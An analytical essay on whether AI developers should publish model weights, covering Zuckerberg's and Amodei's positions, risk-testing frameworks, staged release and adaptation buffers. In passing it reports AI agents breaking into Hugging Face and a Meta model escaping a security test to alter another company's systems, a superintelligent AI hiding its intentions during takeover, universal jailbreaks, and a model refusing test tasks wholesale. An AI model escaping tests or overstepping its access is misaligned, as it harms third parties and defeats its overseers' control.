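Zuckerberg's approach to biological and chemical weapons works less well for open weights. He argues that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Meta could still change a model it runs itself at that point, but it would be too late to change published weights, since even the letter's signatories acknowledge that the developer no longer controls them.

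Much of the essay is about access to Meta's own services. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, an auction for extra computing, and a private mode in which Meta can't see users' information. These could spread the benefits of AI widely, but users can lose access if Meta closes their accounts. His only commitment on weights is that Meta will release "some open source models", under safety criteria that its independent directors would approve.

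He also suggests that wide access might not be enough, because an AI that improves itself could learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing. A company with a share *s* of the world's computing would then have the equivalent of 100*s*, compared with 1 − *s* for everyone else. It would be ahead of all the others combined once *s* exceeded 1/101, or about 1%. If the improvement were part of the model itself, publishing the weights would give everyone the same hundredfold gain and cancel the advantage. But it wouldn't change who owns the chips, and Zuckerberg's solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing and devote most of it to people's goals.

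### Why weights are harder to repair than code

The letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote the software that now supports most of the internet. Its signatories, like Zuckerberg, argue that openness made this software more secure because more people could find and fix its faults. The argument for open weights is that many outsiders will likewise find and fix faults in AI models.

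That process depends on people being able to read the code. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can identify the lines responsible, change them, test the result and send the correction to the maintainers, who check it and pass it on to other users. But nobody can point to the few weights among K3's 2.8 trillion that make it invent a fact. The usual repair is to train the model further, then test whether the fault has gone and whether the training has damaged anything else. If two groups fine-tune the same model to fix different faults, they produce two different models, and combining them is much less dependable than adding two corrections to a program.

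Inspection carries over better than repair. With the weights, researchers can run as many tests as they can afford on a version that won't change, record the calculations inside it, and retrain it to see which behaviour comes back. Developers of closed models can also give outsiders deeper access, and organisations such as METR already test these models from the outside, so Brookings overstates the contrast when it claims that only a company's own staff examine a closed model's inner workings. But outside testers depend on access that the developer can limit or end.

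Users' reasons for installing a correction also differ between programs and models. A security hole in a program usually endangers the program's own users, so most of them want the repair. But if a model will explain how to attack a power station, the danger is to other people, and a user who wants that explanation has good reason to keep the old version.

Cost is another difference. A volunteer can improve Linux with an ordinary computer, and the project can survive if one of its corporate supporters leaves. Volunteers can't afford to train a leading AI model. When Meta turned away from open models, volunteers could still adapt the old Llama models but had no realistic way to build a frontier successor.

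Other benefits of open-source software apply almost fully to open-weight models, such as keeping private data on one's own machines and building new products on the model. Brookings notes that a model running inside an electric vehicle or a rescue drone avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server. That delay may be only tens of milliseconds, but it can still be too long. Brookings also cites Linux and Android as evidence that companies can build highly profitable products on open systems, though it calls the analogy imperfect. The comparison with software supports the arguments about price and independence much better than the argument about security.

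### What happens if American companies stop

Even if open weights are dangerous, the United States might not reduce the danger by restricting its own companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that bills in Congress would allow the open release of frontier models only if their risk is low, and would make it a crime to upload or even download any others. But Chinese companies already publish some of the best open models. If people choose the best model they can get, wherever it comes from, a US restriction would mostly lead users abroad to switch to Chinese models. The United States would lose influence, and powerful open weights would still be available.

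Brookings compares restrictions on foreign open models to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars. High tariffs kept the cars out, and in its view Americans got higher prices and less choice while Chinese manufacturers quickly came to dominate markets elsewhere. Zuckerberg also opposes such restrictions. He wants the US government to loosen its rules on training data and protect distillation so that American open models can compete.

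He considers even a two-month lead over foreign competitors extremely valuable and supports export controls on chips to slow them down. But when an American company publishes its best weights, those competitors can download them the same day. He is betting that worldwide use of American models is worth more than the lead the company gives up.

The argument about foreign competition also depends on Chinese models being about as good as the American ones a restriction would hold back. If an American company publishes something clearly better, it gives everyone a more capable model, including people who want to cause harm. If the two governments agreed on common limits, users would no longer have an equally capable Chinese model to switch to. The argument is a good reason for the United States not to act alone, but it doesn't settle whether some models are too dangerous for anyone to publish.

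## The case for withholding the most dangerous weights

Most people who want to keep dangerous weights closed don't object to publishing the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a statement the company published on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry's open letter. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open weights. US officials were reportedly considering stopping American companies from using Chinese open models, and Amodei argued that such a ban would miss the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

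His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. That could happen whether or not anyone publishes that government's weights. Open weights matter more to his second fear, that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open models may be riskier in this respect because their developers can do little to restrict or monitor their use and cannot withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and tighter limits on chip sales to China and on large-scale distillation.

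Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. Astral Codex Ten calls his position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The programmer Xe Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argues that Anthropic is advocating what amounts to a ban. That is true only if no highly capable open model could pass the tests, which Amodei wants to settle by testing. But if outsiders can always retrain a model to do harm, a strict test would in effect ban the release of the strongest models' weights.

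Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

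Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early, detailed version of the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argue that some future models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They define a "highly capable" model as one that does a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better, which is close to a model that can do most jobs. They avoid the word "frontier" because a model can still be dangerous after better ones exist, so trailing the best models by a few months would not make it safe.

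They also thought it prudent to assume that the generation after GPT-4 might be capable enough to cause extreme harm. Companies have since published the weights of models well beyond GPT-4, and Amodei's 2026 warning is still largely about what models may become able to do. A rule against releasing the weights of any model more capable than GPT-4 would have denied users years of access.

### What a developer gains by waiting

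A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so releasing a dangerous model is harder to correct than withholding a harmless one, which can still be published later. Waiting is valuable when the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision. The difficulty of reversing a release is not enough to justify waiting, because it applies to every model.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. Publishing it would be worth 100 units to the world if it is safe and would do 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous. On average, publishing today is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 units, which is better than the zero units from never publishing.

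Now suppose six months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The delay would reduce the benefit to users by 30 units, because newer models would come out in the meantime. The developer would then publish only if the model is safe, so the average benefit would be 0.95 × (100 − 30) = 66.5 units. Testing first is better, even though publishing today looked worthwhile.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from publishing it if it is, *d* the cost of delay if it is safe, and *q* the chance that testing catches a dangerous model. If the tests never wrongly condemn a safe model, waiting is better when

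*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *d*.

The left side is the harm that testing prevents on average, and the right side is what the delay costs. With perfect tests, waiting stops being worthwhile in this example once the delay costs more than about 53 units. It also stops being worthwhile if the tests miss too much:

| Invented case | Publish now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests, delay costs 30 | 45 | 66.5 |
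| Perfect tests, delay costs 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Tests catch half of dangerous models, delay costs 30 | 45 | 41.5 |

Under the formula, a 5% chance of 1,000 units of harm has almost the same effect as a 0.05% chance of 100,000 units. Someone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can therefore justify withholding almost any model, even if the probability is tiny and nobody knows how to measure it. Much of the disagreement about biological weapons is about probabilities of this kind.

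*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and then released gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

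A careful developer cannot keep a capability out of circulation if its rivals release it. But once users can download an equally good model from a rival, they lose little while the developer tests its own. The developer may lose customers and influence during that time, so it has more reason to hurry than the public does.

Delaying release can also do permanent harm. The programmer antirez, replying to Amodei, points out that if medicine advances more slowly, people may die whom faster progress would have saved. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI might also use the delay to gain power that it would keep after the weights were published. The fact that published weights cannot be recalled is therefore a much stronger argument for a short delay with informative tests than for keeping weights closed indefinitely.

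### Could governments wait for a warning?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that open weights could be dangerous but opposes spending political effort on an early ban. He argues that people resist preparing for disasters but react strongly once a small one happens, so pushing for early action makes sense only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks waiting would be too late for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions, but not for criminal hacking, because governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

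He expects a warning in biology as well. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and he thinks a small attack at that earlier stage would be enough to trigger a ban. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might not be one in time. Going from twofold to a thousandfold would take about three years if AI's contribution doubled every four months, but only nine months if it doubled monthly.

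A ban after the first attack would also leave existing copies in circulation. The attacker might have used an old or weak model while much better ones were already on thousands of disks. Alexander's approach works best if the models involved in the early disasters are far too weak to cause a catastrophe, and if nobody publishes one that could before the government reacts.

### Replacing the specialists an attacker needs

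David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that few people want to commit mass murder. The article adds that those who do seldom have deep biological expertise. Amodei fears that AI will give such people the skills they lack. In a passage from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he argues that unskilled attackers may have the most to gain. He does not expect attacks as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries about how the risk adds up across millions of people and several years.

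A model that can do most jobs would make this worse because an attack takes several kinds of work. An attacker may need a scientist to plan it, a programmer to break into a supplier's systems, and someone who knows how to buy equipment without attracting attention. Narrow AI tools can be dangerous too, and Seger and colleagues cite drug-discovery software that researchers repurposed to design chemical weapons. But a person without training might not know what to do with the results. A broadly competent model could explain them and help with the rest of the plan.

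Recruiting specialists also risks exposing the plot. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit has an independent 20% chance of going to the police. With five recruits, the plot has a 33% chance of staying secret. If a model replaces four of them, that chance rises to 80%. The need for recruits protects against such plots in the same way that a reluctant army protects against a coup, though on a much smaller scale. A model running on the attacker's own computer would remove much of that protection.

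The argument holds only if a lack of expertise is what stops attackers. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t...* asks why detailed forecasts of AI's future ignore viruses made with the help of open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote one of those forecasts, answers that few groups want to make such viruses. He says he would worry much more if someone showed him, for example, ten groups that wanted to make one and lacked only the know-how. Even those groups would still need some practical skill or a skilled helper, because a model that does a microbiologist's desk work does not do the laboratory work.

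The letter's signatories expect wide access to help defenders, because they would get the same digital specialists. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, but he expects defending against it to take years even in the best case. He compares that effort to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

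Papadatos sees a similar imbalance in hacking, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, but Papadatos considers this overstated. Delangue's point is strongest for software that updates automatically and weakest for a hospital with old equipment or a disease that needs a new vaccine.

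### Misuse and theft of closed models

Closing a model does not prevent misuse. Anthropic banned Claude accounts over biological weapons, and The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But once a company knows about a jailbreak, it can repair the model it runs, so keeping the model closed at least gives it a chance to limit the damage.

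Theft is a more serious objection because it is as hard to reverse as publication. Antirez notes that even the most secret model is only a few terabytes of data, so one employee with access could leak it. He also expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company, during tests or through a staff mistake, before the public has the model. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face.

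Still, the risk of theft makes publication the better choice only if it is very high. In the first invented example, with perfect tests, publishing at once would be just as good only if a dangerous model had a 43% chance of being stolen during the six months. That assumes theft does as much harm as publication, although a thief might keep the weights private. But the risk builds up over time. If it were 5% every six months, the chance of theft within five years would be about 40%. A company that plans to withhold a dangerous model for years therefore needs both testing and security strong enough to prevent theft.

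### Who profits from closure

Anthropic makes money by selling access to closed models, so cheap open models threaten its business. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* accuses it of a familiar monopoly strategy of keeping full access to its own technology while mandatory tests and limits on distillation hold back everyone else. Before this dispute, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar charge, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He accused lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating AI's dangers so that governments would require licences and impede open-source competitors.

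Some of Anthropic's proposals fit the accusation better than others. Limits on distillation would protect its products from imitators. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but a closed developer could pass more easily if testers counted the filters and monitoring around its model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, points out that in June, when Washington pulled one of Anthropic's models, the company made the same argument as the letter. But Amodei rejects a ban on Chinese open models, the measure that would most plainly help Anthropic, and acknowledges that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

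A financial motive is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's estimate of the danger, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Many of the people arguing for open weights also have money at stake. The case for withholding doesn't depend on Anthropic, since none of the 22 people who wrote the 2023 paper listed an AI developer as their affiliation. But because developers have a financial interest, someone else should set the tests and judge the results. Antirez reaches the same conclusion, even though he considers open models the mildest of AI's risks. He wants an international safety organisation because he thinks a few chief executives have neither the background nor the legitimacy to make such choices for everyone.

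### What users lose

In security, withholding a model can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. After the break-in, Hugging Face's investigators turned to the open model GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. SaferAI had criticised that model for refusing nothing, but the investigators needed a model that refused less. Antirez describes a similar problem for volunteers who maintain open-source software. They cannot use the best models to find security holes in their own code unless a company admits them to a special cyber programme, while attackers may get that help elsewhere.

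Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, told Bloomberg Television that a ban on open models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). This is a strong objection to a general ban but a weaker one to withholding a few new models, because those companies could keep using the open models they already have, at least until these fell too far behind.

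Seger and colleagues propose ways to reduce the losses from withholding weights. A developer could release a model in stages, give researchers deeper access through a special interface, or let vetted organisations download the weights, with a hidden fingerprint in each copy to help trace leaks. These arrangements suit a security team or a university much better than an ordinary user who wants a model that no company can take away. Someone must also decide who gets access, and Seger and colleagues warn that developers may favour outsiders who support their commercial interests. They suggest that a body representing several groups make those decisions instead. Vetted downloads are also hard to keep secure, as the LLaMA leak showed.

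## The case for deciding release by tested risk

A developer or a government could test each model, estimate how much harm publishing its weights would add, and use the result to decide who gets them. Nobody would then have to settle the dispute over openness for all models at once. This approach would also fill the gap that Amodei's proposal leaves about open models that fail their tests.

### Six steps to an estimate of added risk

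Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess marginal risk in six steps, which they adapted from computer security. One of their examples is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
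2. Describe the risk without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used older techniques to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove such images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the takedowns.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users have fine-tuned open image models to depict specific people, so making these images no longer takes much skill, and several real cases have caused clear harm.
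5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading, but platforms can still act against the images and against models tailored to make them.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. For instance, better safeguards in future models would do nothing about the models people already have.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk in this case, but not in the case of software that finds security holes automatically. Attackers already had such software, defenders could use it too, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model.

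That second conclusion rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need checking again. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance.

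When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that only one covered every step. None of the others was enough to show that open models added risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. They also covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helps explain why people drew such different conclusions from them.

Later work goes into more detail on the first step. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) covers profiling attackers before an open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides them into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. A developer therefore has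 to test what the strongest of these groups could get out of the model.

### Turning the estimate into a decision

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It offers no way to compare the added risk with the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding it, and it can't be used to assess dangers nobody has thought of. A release decision also needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable.

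*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access. Most systems could remain fully open if their developers show that they are low-risk under a credible standard. Developers could do this with a safety case, which makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and arguments. If a frontier model exceeds the safety thresholds, the developer would have to show that it offers a clear scientific benefit, and only credentialed researchers who meet security standards could download it. UK Biobank handles medical data in a similar way. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, where they could use it without being able to copy its weights. If the developer can't show that any form of release is safe, it shouldn't release the model.

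The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, so a developer can't yet tell which tier its model belongs in. Tse and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, the maker of GLM, describe a similar system in more detail:

| Zone | What the assessment finds | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
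| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with added safeguards | Release in stages, admit vetted users, or offer an API while it evaluates publication |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biology or cyber attack | Suspend the release until a new evaluation |

They would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer of an open model can't rely on account checks or filters. Their thresholds also depend on how well society can cope with the harm, so a model that is too risky to release today could become acceptable later.

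The options in the yellow zone give users some of the benefits of open weights while the developer keeps control. Thinking Machines, the US company that makes the open-weight Inkling models, describes a staged release that starts with a limited group using the model through an API. The company would then give the public monitored access, and might eventually publish the weights. Between these stages, it could let users fine-tune the model on its servers.

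At each stage the developer can learn something or help others prepare. Security teams can repair their systems before attackers get the model, and vetted researchers can study its internal workings. Monitoring public use shows what misuse to expect. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in a similar order. It started with vetted security partners, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights last.

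A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small while holding back its weights for testing. A more general argument supports publishing models only once they are behind the frontier. AI Frontiers points out that the risks of such models are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model may bring unfamiliar ones. A closed model's first months in use can therefore show what a comparable open model might do, although they may understate the danger because the closed model's safeguards are in place.

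Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should stop it. A developer that doesn't set those conditions in advance can call a release "staged" and still publish the weights whatever the tests find.

### The advice to monitor and wait

The US government considered this approach in 2024. President Biden had ordered NTIA to report on the risks of publishing weights, and in July it concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended collecting evidence, comparing it with set thresholds, and acting once a threshold was crossed. Restricting open weights immediately would have made the evidence harder to collect. In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, urged policymakers to follow this advice.

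For each risk, NTIA wanted the government to choose early indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. Closed models would be one of the indicators, and NTIA called the time open models take to catch up with them the "policymaking runway". This lag matters because a restriction works best before any open model has the relevant capability. The UK government estimates that the lag in cyber tasks is now four to seven months, which is very little time to pass a law.

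NTIA also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. By August 2026 the White House had a new testing framework run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Forkast reports that developers can voluntarily give CAISI 30 days of early access for cybersecurity tests, but that the framework covers only closed models.

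Those tests still provide some of the early warning NTIA wanted, but they don't show what an open model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that open models should face the same tests. It gives the example of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that this is no reason to test it less rigorously.

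### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a way to get leading American developers to publish tested models. Competition law makes these developers wary of working together, so they have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. Under the proposal, any company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

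The protection is valuable to the companies. Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies about security. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's broader request for a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

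Users would benefit from the schedule because American companies publish open models only when they choose to. A business that needs a steady supply of open models has reason to build on Chinese ones, which made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. A schedule would also make it harder for a company to publish one model and keep its successor closed.

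It is difficult to find models that are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so close to a company's best products that they threaten its intellectual property. The memo argues that such models exist but says the range may be narrow. The range could disappear for a time if the best Chinese open model were too dangerous to pass the evaluation.

The test could also create an odd incentive, since a company that wants the protection but would rather not publish anything benefits when its model fails. The agreement would therefore need a substitute obligation, such as publishing a weaker model. A proposal in *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) might work. It would require large developers to publish small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest closed models and distilled from them, so that outsiders could do safety research. These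 models would be less useful to a business that needs the full model's capabilities.

AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that when competitors cooperate on a safety threshold, a company that helps set it can influence whether and when a rival's model passes. The Manhattan Institute's requirement for independent evaluation helps prevent this only if the participating companies don't also control the standard.

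### How small increases add up

Developers who test their models often compare them with what people can already download. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI compared it with DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, as well as with closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than usual to the change in harmful capability because it could do little once the model was released. A year later, Thinking Machines cleared Inkling because it was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models, which by then included gpt-oss.

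Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's standard "a moving target". To see why this matters, suppose the expected yearly harm from some kind of attack is 100 units before anyone publishes a capable open model. A rule allows any release that raises the harm by no more than 10% over the last open model, and every developer goes right up to the limit. After *n* releases the harm is 100 × 1.1^*n*:

| Release | Expected yearly harm | Increase over the last open model | Increase over the starting point |
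|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |

Every release passes, yet by the eighth the harm has more than doubled. At one release a quarter, that would take two years. A fixed limit of 150 units would have stopped the fifth release. Tightening the moving rule to 2% would only slow the increase, and harm would still exceed 150 units at the 21st release. Imprecise tests make the problem worse, because a test that can't reliably detect a 10% increase may miss it each time.

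When each new model is judged against earlier open releases, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the comparison with earlier releases a "slippery slope". The second paper also objects to treating other available models as the only baseline, since a company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. Trials that compare people using AI with people working without it provide a more stable reference point.

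Tse and colleagues recognise that small risks compound and advise developers to review their thresholds periodically, but they also recommend lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. This means a model of a given capability would need less testing as the frontier advances, even though the advance does not make the model less dangerous. Less testing would be justified only if defences had improved.

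A fixed limit should take such defences into account. If they removed 5% of the remaining harm after every release in the example, total harm would grow by about 4.5% each time, and nine releases would fit under the limit instead of four. The limit should therefore apply to the harm society is likely to suffer, which is much harder to measure than a model's score.

Comparing a model with existing open ones still shows whether withholding it would prevent much harm. If one developer withholds the fifth model in the table and a rival publishes an equivalent, the harm rises to 161 units anyway. A fixed limit therefore protects people only if it applies to every developer that could exceed it.

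### Developers who refuse the test

Developers mostly judge their own releases. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, which is better than relying on internal tests alone, but it still made the final decision itself. Other developers publish no comparable evaluation. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons with DeepSeek's release of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, and there was no common test that could show whether it was.

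Third Way, a US think tank, wants mandatory vetting of frontier models by CAISI or independent organisations, and no public release of models that fail. It considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a testing requirement is effective only if the tester can keep up with new releases. It suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers.

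An American testing body can't make a Chinese company submit its model before release. It could test the model through the company's API if the company sells access before releasing the weights, as happened with Kimi K3. But it probably couldn't fine-tune the model to measure the worst case, and the company could ignore the result. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the full set of tests, but by then the findings can only help people prepare.

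Z.ai helped write a framework, which suggests that some Chinese developers may cooperate voluntarily. The framework would be more convincing if someone other than Z.ai decided which zone the next GLM model belongs in.

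## The case for preparing society for wide access

Testing a model doesn't protect anyone if its developer ignores the result. Some researchers therefore want policy to focus on making misuse fail, because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever one company or country does. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues for this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or build a biological weapon, and that someone will try. But she thinks an indefinite effort to keep such models from the public would probably fail and would damage people's freedom.

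### Why spread may be inevitable

Toner argues that reaching the frontier of AI costs more and more, while reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper once someone has done it. A government can track the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing clusters. But to stop novices from getting help making smallpox, it has to restrict every model above a certain level, and each year more people can afford one. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

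Past prices support her claim. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 required.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that criminals can ignore licensing rules. They also think restrictions would make society more fragile. If most products relied on the same few models, an attacker could exploit one flaw in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

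Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), describes how the US government once tried to restrict encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Encryption is an imperfect precedent for AI, because it mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that helps make pathogens endangers everyone else.

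Falling costs make it very likely that a capability will spread eventually, but they don't determine how soon. Suppose a model with a new capability costs $500 million to train, and that cost falls tenfold every two years, as it did for GPT-3. If nobody published the weights, an organisation with $5 million would have to wait four years. Everyone currently gets a comparable model within months because a handful of companies choose to publish their weights. If only American companies stopped, developers could switch to Chinese models. Developers have already made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. But if the Chinese companies stopped too, the wait would be much longer, and defenders could use the extra years to prepare.

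### How an adaptation buffer works

Toner calls the time available for preparation an "adaptation buffer". It fits into a sequence of four events:

1. A closed model gains a dangerous capability, such as finding security holes in widely used software.
2. The developer or an outside tester recognises what attackers could do with it.
3. Defenders repair the software, screen purchases of dangerous materials or prepare for an attack.
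4. An open model gains the same capability, and anyone can use it.

The buffer is the time between the second event and the fourth. If *L* is the open-closed lag, *e* is how long after the closed model's appearance someone recognises the danger, and *D* is how long the defence takes to build, the defence is ready in time when

*D* ≤ *L* − *e*.

A forecast made before the closed model exists makes *e* negative and lengthens the buffer. Toner therefore values uplift trials, which can show that a capability is close. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. She also supports lengthening *L* by modestly delaying the publication of open equivalents of frontier models.

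If people recognise the danger as soon as the closed model appears, *e* is zero and the buffer equals the lag, roughly four to ten months. Two recent cases show how much defenders can do in that time.

In August 2026, people using AI models sent private reports of serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, PHP's maintainers worked on a fix for two months and released it in October. Blake writes in *The vulnerability crisis* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA gives even the most critical organisations 30 days to patch internet-facing systems. On that schedule, about three months would pass between the reports and the deadline for installing the fix.

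The second case is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that a presidential order of 5 May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the existing US rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and that it takes full effect in October 2027.

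| Defence | Time taken | With a 4-month buffer | With a 10-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fix for PHP and install it | about 3 months | ready 1 month early | ready 7 months early |
| Replace the US rules on DNA screening | about 29 months | 25 months late | 19 months late |

Even if the White House had met its deadline and then phased in the policy at the same speed, the work would have taken about 14 months. The White House also had a lot of earlier work to build on. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from chemicals, and to software that suppliers began using voluntarily a few years later.

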